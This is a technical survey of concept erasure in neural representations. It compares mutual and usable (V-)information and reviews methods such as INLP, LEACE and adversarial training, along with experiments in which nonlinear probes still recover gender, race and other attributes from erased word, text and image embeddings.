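I(t(X);Z) ≤ I(X;Z).

Computing t(X) first can't help an observer with no limits. Any predictor f that works on t(X) gives a predictor f(t(x)) that works on X, and the observer could already have used that one.

The inequality can fail for an observer restricted to V, because V may not contain f(t(x)). On the square, if t appends the product x₁x₂ to the vector, mutual information stays at 1 bit but linear V-information rises from 0 bits to 1. V-information can't rise if V contains f(t(x)) for every f in V. This condition holds when t is a linear map and V is the set of linear classifiers, because a linear classifier applied after a linear map is still linear.

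Xu and colleagues illustrate the failure with RSA, a standard method of encryption. Anyone with the public key and unlimited time can decrypt a message, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with any label, such as the message's topic. But if V contains ordinary language-processing models, the encrypted version has almost no usable information about the topic until it is decrypted. Similarly, the features a trained network computes from an image can't have more mutual information with the label than the pixels do, but a simple classifier predicts the label far better from the features.

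I_V(X→Z) has an arrow because V-information, unlike mutual information, can differ between the two directions. Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, tested this with rule 30, a simple update rule for rows of binary cells that researchers believe is hard to run backwards. A transformer reached the lowest possible loss when it predicted the result of eight updates from the starting row, but not when it predicted the starting row from the result.

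An erasure guarantee against V therefore covers only the processing that classifiers in V can perform. The linear guarantee does not cover an attacker who computes one product before running a logistic regression, and a downstream classifier can sometimes expose the concept by accident.

### Estimating V-information from a sample

V-information can be measured from a sample because it restricts the family of predictors, and a restricted family can't memorize everything. Mutual information allows all predictors, so if no two vectors in the sample are identical, some predictor memorizes every label. Fitting the best predictor then gives an estimate equal to the full entropy of the concept, whether or not the concept has been erased.

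Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error. Suppose every log-probability that a predictor in V can give lies between −B and B. Then with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the V-information in a sample of N examples differs from the true value by at most

4R_N + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

R_N is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how closely its log-probabilities can follow N random coin flips. For typical families, R_N shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as the second term does. A more flexible family has a larger R_N, so the estimate needs more examples.

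In practice, the bound is too loose to certify a small ε. If no probability falls below 1/32, so that B = 5 bits, the second term alone is 0.24 bits with 10,000 examples and 90% confidence. Reducing it to 0.01 bits takes about six million examples. The theorem covers the worst case over the whole family, but the log loss of one fixed probe can be estimated much more precisely on new data. If the probe's penalties have a standard deviation of 1 bit, the estimate's standard error with 10,000 examples is 0.01 bits.

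But one probe's loss bounds V-information only from below, whereas guardedness is a claim that no predictor in V does better. A trained logistic regression comes close to the best predictor in its family, because the loss is convex and training finds the best weights for the sample. A large neural network is not guaranteed to be the best in its family after training, as Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge, and researchers assume that it is. This assumption is convenient for showing that a representation contains information, but it is risky in tests of erasure, because a badly trained attacker produces the same low estimate of V-information as a successful eraser.

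### From accuracy to bits

Papers on erasure usually report an attacker's accuracy, which also gives a lower bound on mutual information. Suppose an attacker guesses a balanced binary concept with accuracy a. Turn the guesses into probabilities by giving a to the guessed class and 1 − a to the other. The average log loss is

H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a).

Pimentel and colleagues' lower bound, derived from a probe's log loss, then gives I(X;Z) ≥ 1 − H(a). For an accuracy of 85%, H(a) is 0.61 bits, so the representation carries at least 0.39 bits about the concept.

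| Attacker's accuracy | Mutual information is at least |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.01 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 85% | 0.39 bits |
| 95% | 0.71 bits |
| 99% | 0.92 bits |

The probe in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment predicted race with 64.5% accuracy, so the vectors carried at least 0.06 bits of information about race. If the classes are unequal, the entropy of the concept replaces the 1 in the bound. With 70% men, the entropy is 0.88 bits, so an accuracy of 85% implies at least 0.27 bits, while an accuracy of 70% gives a lower bound of zero. The accuracy has to be measured on examples that the attacker did not train on, and a small test set makes the bound uncertain.

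Conversely, if mutual information is below 0.01 bits, no attacker can guess a balanced binary concept with more than about 56% accuracy.

Neither direction holds for linear V-information. A straight line classifies three of the square's four corners correctly, so the mutual information is at least 0.19 bits, yet linear V-information is 0. The argument for the bound uses probabilities that jump from 1 − a to a at the line, which no logistic regression on the two coordinates can output. Neural networks can approximate this jump, so the bound also holds for their V-information.

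### The strongest probe or the relevant one

Researchers debated how powerful a probe should be well before these definitions of guardedness existed. The usual advice was to keep probes simple, so that they would find structure in the representation instead of learning the task themselves. Hewitt and Liang (2019) made this measurable with control tasks, which assign each word a random label. A probe can do well on a control task only by memorizing each word's label. They recommended probes with high selectivity, meaning much higher accuracy on the real task than on the control task.

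Pimentel and colleagues think this is a mistake. If probing is meant to measure mutual information, every probe gives a lower bound, and the best-performing probe gives the tightest one, however complex it is. There is then no difference between a representation encoding a property and a probe learning to predict it. They also object that selectivity penalizes memorization, which is a normal part of knowing a language. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) agrees that an ideal probe would measure mutual information, but calls that quantity intractable.

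Their argument is stronger for erasure than for ordinary probing, because showing that a concept is gone requires every probe to fail, while a simple probe can be enough to show that it is present.

Mutual information ignores how hard the information is to use. A theorem by Pimentel and colleagues implies that, by this measure, BERT's vectors are no more informative than the raw text. A similar problem arises in erasure. When LEACE deletes one of 768 dimensions, two different vectors become identical only if they differ exactly along the deleted direction. BERT can produce only countably many vectors, so such a pair would be a coincidence. If there is no such pair, mutual information is the same before and after erasure, although logistic regression could predict the concept only before.

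Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much information BERT and fastText carry about part of speech in eleven languages, training 50 multilayer perceptrons for each estimate. In theory, BERT carries at least as much information as fastText, because a BERT vector identifies the word and fastText gives each word one fixed vector. But the estimates were lower for BERT in six languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about part of speech remained with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the lookup from word to fastText vector with limited data. Their estimates therefore depended on what their probes could learn, which makes the estimates much closer to V-information than to mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction" and mention the work of Xu and colleagues as possibly providing one.

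*Use and usability* (2026), an interdisciplinary paper on what counts as a representation, distinguishes four properties that this dispute conflates: whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether its format is usable, and whether the system actually uses it. Mutual information measures only the first, while V-information measures whether the format is usable for a particular reader. The two measures can differ greatly. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a label encoded in a highly nonlinear form can have high mutual information but low usable information for linear predictors.

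So the choice depends on who will read the vectors. If only a fixed type of model will read them, such as a logistic regression that scores loan applications, V-information for that type is the relevant number, and a stronger probe's success doesn't refute a claim of removal. If hospitals or companies release the vectors, attackers choose their own V, and Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the best available probe is right. Even then, the result is V-information for the largest family tried, and should be reported with that family named.

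### Counting the effort

V-information treats every predictor in V as equally available, regardless of how many labelled examples an attacker needs to find it. Suppose a vector has 20 coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the concept is their product. Mutual information is 1 bit, as in the square, but a probe that memorizes corners has to see most of the 1,048,576 combinations. If the attacker assumes that the label is the product of some subset of coordinates, a little over 20 examples are usually enough to work out which subset. The number of examples an attacker needs therefore depends on the attacker's assumptions as well as on the vectors.

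*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) includes this effort in the score. Imagine a sender who wants to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the representations. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next ones. The total length of this online code is

L = Σ −log₂ fᵢ[xᵢ](zᵢ),

where fᵢ is the probe after training on the first i − 1 examples. Early labels are expensive because the probe knows little. If it learns quickly the total stays low, and if it needs most of the data the total is high even when its final accuracy is excellent. Voita (2020), in *mdl probes*, a post about the paper, describes description length as capturing both the quality of a probe and the effort needed to reach it.

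The paper's comparison with control tasks shows how this changes the results. At the lowest layer, a probe with 500 hidden units was 93.5% accurate on a linguistic task and 96.2% accurate on a control task with random labels, so by accuracy the random labels looked easier to read from the vectors. But the code was 170 kilobits long for the linguistic task and 313 for the control task, because the probe had to learn the random labels word by word. With 50 hidden units, accuracy was instead higher on the linguistic task, at 93.7% compared with 93.1%, while the code for the linguistic task was still shorter, at 166 kilobits compared with 416.

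For erasure, description length distinguishes between a concept that an attacker can recover with a few hundred labels and one that requires a million. This helps a defender whose attackers have little labelled data. But requiring more labels offers no lasting protection, because once an attacker has trained a probe, they can apply it to every further vector.

Finzi and colleagues generalize the idea from probes to computer programs. For an observer with a time limit T, they look for the program P that minimizes

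|P| + E[−log₂ P(Z|X)],

where X and Z stand for a whole dataset of inputs and labels, and |P| is the length of the program in bits. The second term, at the best program, is the time-bounded entropy: what still looks random to this observer. The length of that program is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that the observer can learn. A rough way to estimate it is to add up how far a model's loss during training exceeds its final loss, which is also the part of the online code that pays for learning. V-information has no counterpart to the first term, since it charges nothing for a complicated predictor.

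One of their theorems concerns pseudorandom generators, functions that stretch k random bits into a longer string of n bits. The string's Shannon entropy is still k. If such generators exist, as cryptographers believe, its entropy for any observer limited to polynomial time is nearly n. A deterministic computation can therefore make data less predictable for a bounded observer, the opposite of what decryption does. An eraser could in principle work this way, scrambling a concept so that no feasible predictor can recover it, even though the mutual information is unchanged. But the theorem is about how computing time grows with k, so it doesn't guarantee that an ordinary eraser can hide a concept this way in a fixed vector of 768 numbers.

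Other recent work applies V-information to observers outside machine learning. *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025) uses it to rate images by how much task-relevant information a given class of observers can extract, independently of any decision threshold. Frey and Ethayarajh fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict an AI agent's decision about each product listing on Etsy, an online marketplace, once with the listing's text and once without it. After the release of ChatGPT, the usable information in the listings rose by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the maximum possible increase. In their human study, the information people could use changed little or not at all.

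## What do classifiers recover after linear erasure?

Classifiers have recovered gender from vectors treated to remove it, for two different reasons. Some treatments removed one direction but left other linear traces, so a linear classifier could still recover gender. Later treatments removed those traces too, but a nonlinear classifier still succeeded. The first result is not evidence against linear erasure, because linear traces remained, although papers often cite both results that way.

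### Removing one direction

Gonen and Goldberg tested two word embeddings that had been treated to remove gender information. One came from Bolukbasi and colleagues, who subtracted a gender direction from trained vectors. The other was GN-GloVe, a 2018 embedding by Zhao and others, whose training pushes gender into the last coordinate of each vector so that users can drop that coordinate. Gonen and Goldberg excluded words gendered by definition, such as *mother*, and labelled the rest male or female by projecting each word's untreated vector onto the difference between the vectors for *he* and *she*.

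They then took the 500 most male and 500 most female words and ran k-means on the treated vectors. K-means sorts points into groups around centres, here two, without using the labels. The groups matched the original gender of 92.5% of the words after Bolukbasi and colleagues' treatment, compared with 99.9% before it. The match was 85.6% for GN-GloVe and 100% for an untreated embedding trained on the same text.

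This result is about linear traces. With two centres a and b, k-means puts a point x in the first group if it is closer to a, and

‖x − a‖² < ‖x − b‖² exactly when 2x·(b − a) < ‖b‖² − ‖a‖².

Subtracting a point's squared distances to two k-means centers cancels the term ‖x‖² and leaves a weighted sum of the coordinates and a threshold. The boundary between the two groups is therefore a flat surface, so some linear classifier reaches 92.5% accuracy on these words after the treatment.

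Gonen and Goldberg trained a kernel machine to predict gender from the embeddings of 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words, then tested it on the other 4,000. They used an RBF kernel, in which similarity falls off with distance. Accuracy fell from 98.25% to 88.88% after Bolukbasi and colleagues' treatment, and was 96.53% on GN-GloVe, compared with 98.65% on the untreated embedding. An RBF kernel can draw nearly straight boundaries as well as curved ones, so these scores don't show that the surviving information was nonlinear. Ravfogel and colleagues later removed ten hand-picked directions, defined by pairs such as *she* and *he*, from another embedding. A linear classifier still predicted gender with 80.7% accuracy.

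After a direction is deleted, classifiers can still recover some of its information from other coordinates that correlate with it. Suppose a word's component along the gender direction and one other coordinate both follow a standard normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.5. After erasure sets the gender component to zero, the sign of the other coordinate still matches the sign of the lost component for 67% of words. It matches for 88% of words whose gender component was two standard deviations from the mean. With hundreds of coordinates, a classifier can combine many weak correlations to predict the sign more accurately.

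The 5,000 test words were the most gendered of 26,189, so the scores overstate how well a classifier would do on a typical word.

### A fix and a test with the same definition

Gonen and Goldberg mainly criticize the earlier work for using the same definition of bias to remove it and to test for it. Bolukbasi and colleagues defined a word's bias as its projection on the gender direction, then subtracted it. Measuring the projection afterwards will therefore show no bias, whatever else the vector contains. Even the analogies that crowd workers rated were analogies to *she* and *he*. Gonen and Goldberg accept that the direction is a good indicator of gender associations, but deny that it determines them.

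After debiasing, *nurse* is no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. Gonen and Goldberg counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had been male-biased before debiasing. The correlation between this count and the word's original bias was 0.741 before debiasing and 0.686 after. They consider these associations between words more likely to lead to discrimination than a word's closeness to *he* or *she*. A classifier that screens résumés could learn to favour men from stereotyped terms without ever using either pronoun. Bolukbasi and colleagues had described this "indirect bias" in a longer version of their paper but, according to Gonen and Goldberg, did not measure how much of it survived.

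The same criticism applies to anyone who checks LEACE with a linear probe on the data used to fit it.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel and colleagues replaced hand-picked directions with learned ones. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats a short procedure. For a binary concept:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept, and call its weight vector w.
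2. Subtract from every vector its component along w: x ← x − (x·w / w·w) w.
3. Train a new classifier on the resulting vectors and remove its direction in the same way.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than chance.

After the subtraction, the old classifier gives every vector the same score. The vectors no longer vary along w, so giving weight to that direction would not improve the next classifier, and its weight vector is orthogonal to w. Each round therefore removes one new dimension. The rounds combine into a single projection matrix that can be applied to new vectors.

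One round of INLP is usually not enough, because it removes the direction that best separates two classes, which can differ from the direction between their means. In the earlier example, x₁ and Z are independent, each +1 or −1, and x₂ = x₁ + Z. A classifier that computes x₂ − x₁ predicts Z perfectly. After INLP removes that direction, only x₁ + x₂ remains, which is 3 or −1 when Z = 1 and 1 or −3 when Z = −1. The class means still differ, so a linear classifier still beats chance. A second round removes the only remaining dimension, so it also erases x₁, whereas LEACE keeps x₁ intact.

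Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to GloVe, another word embedding, limited to its 150,000 most common words. They used the 7,500 most male, 7,500 most female and 7,500 neutral words, again labelled by projection onto the difference between the vectors for *he* and *she*, and kept 30% for testing. Each round trained a three-class classifier, so it could remove up to three directions.

The erasure removed the linear traces of gender that Gonen and Goldberg had found in the older embeddings. A linear classifier told male from female words with 100% accuracy before the erasure and 49.3% after 35 rounds. Accuracy was already down to 54.4% after ten rounds, compared with 80.7% after removing ten hand-picked directions. The match between k-means clusters and gender fell from 100%, a perfect match, to 0.31%.

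A neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, which implies at least 0.39 bits of information. Ravfogel and colleagues had expected this, because they designed INLP only for linear guardedness. Each round trains a linear classifier and removes what that classifier used, so a pattern that no linear classifier can use never triggers a removal. On the square of four points, the first classifier has zero weights, so INLP stops without changing anything.

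In their neighbour test, too, the correlation between a profession's original bias and the bias of its 100 nearest neighbours was still 0.734 after INLP, compared with 0.852 before. Labelling a word by its neighbours is itself a form of nonlinear classification. Ravfogel and colleagues add that *chemist* may count as male by this measure only because it is near other scientific words that were originally male-biased.

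### An attacker that failed and then succeeded

In a footnote, Ravfogel and colleagues report that the RBF kernel machine Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance after INLP. But in *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) used the same training and test data, and their RBF kernel machine recovered gender with 94.42% accuracy after INLP, while a linear classifier reached only 55.03%.

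The cause of the disagreement is unclear. It may be the width of the kernel, which sets how fast similarity falls off with distance. If the width is far too small, every new word looks equally unlike all the training words, and the classifier gives the same answer every time. The number of INLP rounds may also have differed. Either way, a single nonlinear classifier scoring at chance is weak evidence that a concept is gone, because the same kind of classifier may score very differently with other settings.

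Iskander and colleagues also attacked the representations of three text encoders. For BERT and its later variant RoBERTa, the concept was the gender of people in short online biographies. For DeepMoji, it was race, with the dialect of tweets as a proxy. Besides INLP, they tested RLACE, a 2022 method that trains a projection and a linear adversary against each other. The table gives each attacker's accuracy in predicting the concept.

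| Data and encoder | Eraser | Attacker | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe words | INLP | RBF kernel machine | 100% | 94.4% |
| GloVe words | RLACE | RBF kernel machine | 100% | 92.5% |
| Biographies, BERT | INLP | network, two hidden layers | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| Biographies, BERT | RLACE | network, two hidden layers | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| Biographies, RoBERTa | INLP | network, two hidden layers | 97.3% | 81.3% |
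| Biographies, RoBERTa | RLACE | network, two hidden layers | 97.3% | 90.9% |
| Tweets, DeepMoji | INLP | network, two hidden layers | 75.7% | 62.3% |
| Tweets, DeepMoji | RLACE | network, two hidden layers | 75.7% | 61.9% |

These accuracies understate the effect of erasure. Iskander and colleagues also report compression, a score based on description length that is higher when a concept is easier to extract. For BERT, INLP lowered compression from 30.8 to 7.8 but lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points. Gender became much harder to learn from the vectors, but an attacker with 255,000 labelled biographies could still learn it.

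For the biographies and tweets, however, we can't tell how much of the recovery was nonlinear. INLP and RLACE aren't guaranteed to remove all linear information, so the networks in the table could have used leftover linear traces as well as nonlinear ones. LEACE allows a cleaner test because it makes the class means exactly equal on the data used to fit it.

### Current language models

*MANCE* reports the largest recent test of this kind. It uses vectors from the middle layers of 13 open language models, which have 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and come from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families. The concepts are gender in the biographies, safety (whether annotators judged a model's response to be safe) and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Each combination of model and concept has 7,200 training and 2,400 test examples. The attacker is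 a small network with 128 hidden units, trained after the erasure for at most 200 steps.

*MANCE* also reports results for applying LEACE and then projecting out the two directions in which the covariances of the two classes differ most. The chance level in the table is the share of the more common class, averaged over the models.

| Concept | Eraser | Chance level | Mean accuracy, 13 models | Lowest and highest model |
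|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | LEACE | 53.9% | 74.3% | 53.9% to 88.9% |
| Gender | LEACE and two covariance directions | 53.9% | 68.7% | 56.2% to 81.5% |
| Safety | LEACE | 51.0% | 73.2% | 58.9% to 83.7% |
| Safety | LEACE and two covariance directions | 51.0% | 62.5% | 51.0% to 82.1% |
| Sycophancy | LEACE | 56.0% | 69.3% | 55.0% to 92.0% |
| Sycophancy | LEACE and two covariance directions | 56.0% | 56.3% | 54.3% to 67.5% |

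After LEACE, the attacker clearly beat chance in 34 of the 39 combinations. It must have learned a nonlinear pattern, because the class means are equal on the 7,200 training examples and a linear probe trained on them would have learned nothing. Its test scores may still partly reflect linear signal, since the means are equal only on the examples used to fit LEACE and can differ slightly on new ones. *MANCE* scores the erased vectors only with a nonlinear probe, so the amount of linear signal in the test scores is unknown.

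The concepts differ in how much of the nonlinear information is confined to a few directions. For sycophancy, removing two more directions lowered the attacker's accuracy to the majority share in 12 of 13 models, and in Mistral-7B accuracy fell from 92.0% to 55.1%. Almost everything this attacker could use for sycophancy was a difference in covariance along two directions, as in the example of a narrow and a wide normal distribution. For gender and safety, much more information remained after the same removal. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy fell only from 88.9% to 79.4% for gender and from 83.7% to 82.1% for safety.

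INLP did slightly better than LEACE, leaving the attacker 13.6 points above chance on average, compared with 18.6. The comparison favours INLP because *MANCE* reports whichever round erased best on the test examples, as long as accuracy on a second task that erasure should not affect fell by no more than a set limit. Even so, the attacker recovered gender from Llama-3.2-3B with 85.6% accuracy and safety with 83.1%. Its accuracy on sycophancy was close to chance.

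### A low score can be a failed attack

In the table, the attacker's lowest accuracy for gender after LEACE was 53.9%, exactly chance level, on Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy rose to 60.6% after the further projection removed more of the same vectors.

The projection can't have added information about gender or made gender more usable for this attacker. Because the projection is linear, a network can perform it in its first layer, so whatever a network computes from the projected vectors, a network of the same size can compute from the original ones. The best network of that size must therefore do at least as well on the original vectors as on the projected ones. The score of 53.9% reflects a probe that failed to train well, and gender was still recoverable.

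The other four chance-level results after LEACE, all for sycophancy, also equal the majority class's share exactly. A probe that predicts the same class for every input gets this score, whether the concept is gone or training got stuck. A small, briefly trained probe therefore gives a low estimate of what remains. Comparisons between models are uncertain for the same reason. For gender, accuracy rises with size from 70.9% to 85.7% among the Qwen2.5 models but falls from 72.2% to 63.8% between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, perhaps because a small probe of fixed size performs worse on longer vectors.

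### Image encoders

Results for vision models are more mixed. *MANCE* erased each of 40 facial attributes from vectors that OpenAI's image encoder CLIP computed for CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. It then tested whether the same small network could recover each attribute. The figures are percentage points above the accuracy of always giving the more common answer.

| Attribute | After LEACE | After INLP |
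|---|---|---|
| Wearing lipstick | 40.0 | 39.0 |
| Male | 37.3 | 36.3 |
| Smiling | 30.3 | 22.3 |
| Heavy makeup | 25.0 | 26.0 |
| Young | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Mean of all 40 attributes | 6.4 | 5.5 |

The average is low because the attacker was at chance for 16 attributes after LEACE and for 26 after INLP. Many of these, such as baldness and pale skin, are rare, and accuracy is a poor measure of whether a rare attribute can be recovered. If 2% of the people are bald, a test set of 300 photographs includes about six bald people, and a probe that always answers "not bald" is 98% accurate. That probe could still score the bald faces well above the rest, with every score below the threshold for answering "bald". With only 1,200 training photographs for vectors of 768 numbers, the class means are also poorly estimated, so leftover linear signal may account for more of these scores than of the scores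 for language models.

He and colleagues found another way to recover an erased concept, using four vision encoders and 85 pairs of CelebA attributes. In each pair, one attribute was the task to preserve and the other was the concept to erase. After LEACE, the erased attribute was still detectable in every encoder among photographs with the same task label. An attacker who knows the task label therefore needs only a separate linear classifier for each label to detect the erased attribute.

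A nonlinear classifier can use a person's profession to recover gender without being given the profession, as long as the vector encodes it. In the square example, x₁ can represent profession, with 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons. Among nurses, x₂ is 1 for women and −1 for men, and among surgeons the signs are reversed. Gender is linearly guarded overall, but within either profession a single threshold on x₂ predicts it perfectly. A network can determine the profession from x₁ and apply the matching rule to x₂. Ravfogel and colleagues worried that gender in real biographies could likewise be guarded in the whole dataset but recoverable among nurses, so their version of INLP for biographies trains each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession.

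### Does the probe supply the information?

A network trained on thousands of labelled examples might learn the answers itself instead of finding them in the vectors. Hewitt and Liang showed that this can happen, using control tasks that assign each word a random label. Probes often did well on these tasks because the same words occur in the training and test text. A high score for part of speech may therefore show only that the vector identifies the word and that the probe has learned which part of speech goes with each word.

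Testing on new words prevents a classifier from scoring well through memorization, which testing on new sentences doesn't do. None of the 4,000 test words in Gonen and Goldberg's experiment was among the 1,000 training words. If the labels had been random, memorizing the training words wouldn't have helped, and the expected accuracy would have been 50%, with a margin of about 1.6 points for a test of this size. The 88.88% accuracy therefore can't come from memorization. The same holds for the 85.0% after INLP, since each word has one vector and the random split puts it in either the training or the test set. Memorization is even less of a concern for the k-means result, because k-means used no labels.

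The argument holds for any probe, however powerful. Suppose X and Z are independent, and the test examples are independent of the training examples. Once training is over, the probe f is a fixed function, so f(X) is independent of Z too. Its expected accuracy is then

Σ P(f(X) = z) · P(Z = z) ≤ max P(Z = z),

which is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. A probe that reliably beats this on independent test examples proves that the vectors carry information about the concept. Its size or the number of its training labels makes no difference.

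The assumption about the test examples can fail when X-rays of one patient, or biographies of one person, end up on both sides of the split. A strong probe can then identify the person and reproduce the label it learned for them. If it does this for 20% of the test examples and guesses the rest with 50% accuracy, it will score 60% even if the vectors reveal nothing about the concept for new people. A control task can detect this by giving each person a random label and testing whether a retrained probe still scores 60%. He et al. avoid the problem by keeping all X-rays of a patient, and all photographs of a person, on the same side of the split.

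### Direct traces and inference from other properties

Even without memorization, a probe can learn from its labels that sports terms tend to be male, then use a vector's information about sport to infer the gender of a sports term that wasn't in its training data. Pimentel and colleagues would not distinguish this from reading gender from the vector. For privacy they are right, since an attacker learns the concept either way.

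Some experiments erase part of speech from a language model's representations to find out whether the model uses it. After linear erasure, a vector may still identify its word, and a neural network trained as a probe can learn from labels that *table* is usually a noun. The probe's success shows that part of speech is still recoverable, but it doesn't show that the model's own later layers could recover it, because they never received the probe's labels.

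He and colleagues calculate how much of an attacker's success the task label alone could explain, an inference they call imputation. For a binary task and a binary concept, an attacker who sees only the task label can reach an AUROC of

½ + |π₁ − π₀|/2,

where π₁ and π₀ are the shares of people with a positive task label among those with and without the concept. In the chest X-ray example, 80% of the patients with a tube and 20% of those without had a collapsed lung, so the diagnosis alone gives an AUROC of 0.8. If an attacker scores above 0.8, the vectors reveal something about the tube beyond the diagnosis. A lower score doesn't rule this out, because an attacker can fail to use the diagnosis and still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

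The same caution applies to the biography results. Profession predicts gender in that dataset, and *MANCE* uses how well profession can be predicted to measure what erasure should preserve. The chance level is the share of the more common gender, so it doesn't account for what an attacker could infer from profession alone. The attacker's 88.9% accuracy on Llama-3.2-3B shows that the vectors still carry information about gender, but an unknown part of it may be information about profession that the eraser was supposed to keep.

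## Does protection against one nonlinear classifier carry over to others?

One way to address nonlinear leaks is to use a nonlinear classifier during erasure and change the vectors until it fails. Researchers have done this with adversarial training, which updates a network and an opposing classifier together, and with kernel erasure, which applies a linear method to a longer list of nonlinear features. Both can bring the classifier used during erasure close to chance, but in the main experiments other nonlinear classifiers still recovered the concept. In one case, a newly trained copy of the same classifier also recovered it.

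### How adversarial training works

Elazar and Goldberg found information about race, gender and age in vectors built for unrelated tasks, and also tried to remove it. Their network has an encoder h, which reads a tweet word by word and outputs a vector, and two small classifiers with one hidden layer each. The main classifier c predicts the task label y from the vector, for example whether the tweet is positive. The training adversary a predicts the concept z from the same vector.

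Training adjusts the adversary to minimize its own loss, L(a(h(x)), z). It adjusts the encoder and the main classifier to minimize

L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(a(h(x)), z).

Because of the minus sign, the encoder's loss falls when the adversary does badly. The weight λ (1 by default) sets how much this counts relative to the main task.

A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary lets both be trained in a single run. The layer passes vectors forward unchanged. During the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient, which measures how the adversary's loss changes with those vectors, by −λ. The same backward pass therefore updates the adversary to lower its loss and the encoder to raise it.

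### The adversary fails but a fresh attacker succeeds

In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment on sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy dropped to about 50% early in training and stayed there, which would usually count as success. After 50 passes through the data, it was 49.0%. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the adversary's architecture on the same tweets. The new classifier reached 56.0% accuracy.

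The other three settings had the same problem. The last column gives the difference between the attacker's accuracy and the training adversary's, in percentage points.

| Main task | Concept | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 5.0 |
| Mention of another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 9.2 |
| Mention of another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 8.0 |
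| Mention of another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 6.9 |

(The paper's table gives a gap of 5.0 for the first row, although 56.0% and 49.0% differ by 7.0.)

Adversarial training removed about half of the attacker's advantage over chance for race, but little of it for gender and age. The remaining information was small when measured in bits. An accuracy of 56.0% implies at least 0.01 bits of information about race, and an accuracy of 63.1% implies at least 0.05. But anyone who relied on the adversary's score would have concluded that no information remained.

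Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the concept remained because the encoder had overfit, cleaning only the tweets it trained on. They trained attackers on 90% of the encoder's own training tweets and scored them on the other 10%. Accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the concept remained even in tweets the encoder had trained on. On 166,000 tweets not used in adversarial training, the race attacker reached 59.7%, higher than before. Rare words may explain part of the leak. Tweets whose race label the attackers consistently got right contained rarer words, which the encoder had fewer chances to adjust.

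### How an adversary can stay at chance

A very small model illustrates another possible cause. Let z be +1 or −1, and let the encoder output the single number sz. The adversary multiplies this number by a weight w and predicts z from the sign of the result, so it is right when ws is positive. Its log loss is ln(1 + e^(−ws)). With gradient reversal, λ = 1 and very small steps, the two parameters change at the rates

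dw/dt = gs and ds/dt = −gw,

where g is the same positive number in both. Then w² + s² never changes, because its rate of change is 2wgs − 2sgw = 0. The pair (w, s) circles the origin. The adversary is right on half of the circle and wrong on the other half, and the vector lacks the concept only at the two instants per lap when s = 0. If training stops at any other moment, a new attacker only has to learn the current sign of s, and it will then predict z perfectly.

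Real encoders are far more complicated than this model, and Elazar and Goldberg call the gap surprising without settling its cause. But the model shows that the adversary's score at any moment measures the performance of one particular function, f₀. If f₀ is at chance, then one member of the class V of networks with that architecture fails. Guardedness against V requires every member to fail, including those that training would reach from a fresh start. Rotating all the vectors by a random angle would also defeat most fixed classifiers, without removing any information.

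More recent work has found the same gap. *TEMPER* (2026), which removes gender and ethnicity from the vectors of face recognition systems, reports that an attacker trained afterwards can still predict the attribute even when the classifier the method trained against is at chance. It therefore measures leakage as the worst case over four families of attackers. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), even logistic regression recovered a considerable amount of the attributes after adversarial training, so the method failed to achieve linear guardedness, the weakest of the three definitions.

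Some evidence favours adversarial training. Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, repeated Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test on an embedding of 1,312 words from the novella *Metamorphosis*. After adversarial training, the k-means clusters matched the original gender of 66% of the most gendered words, compared with 88.9% after subtracting the gender direction. But Kenna did not train a classifier on the treated vectors, and a trained classifier might have recovered gender much more accurately.

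### Larger adversaries and several at once

Elazar and Goldberg tried to close the gap with stronger adversarial training. They enlarged the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, raised λ, and trained the encoder against several adversaries with different random starting weights.

Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8% for race in the sentiment experiment, from 58.5% to 54.1% for gender, and from 57.3% to 55.7% for age. With ten, the network could no longer learn its main task. Larger adversaries had less predictable effects. One with 5,000 units lowered the attacker's accuracy on gender to 55.6% but raised it on age to 60.2%, higher than with no adversary. Raising λ to 5 lowered the attacker's accuracy on age to 53.2% but also reduced performance on the main task by 3.5 points. In the sentiment experiment, the same change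 reduced the main classifier to chance. Combining these changes did not help either.

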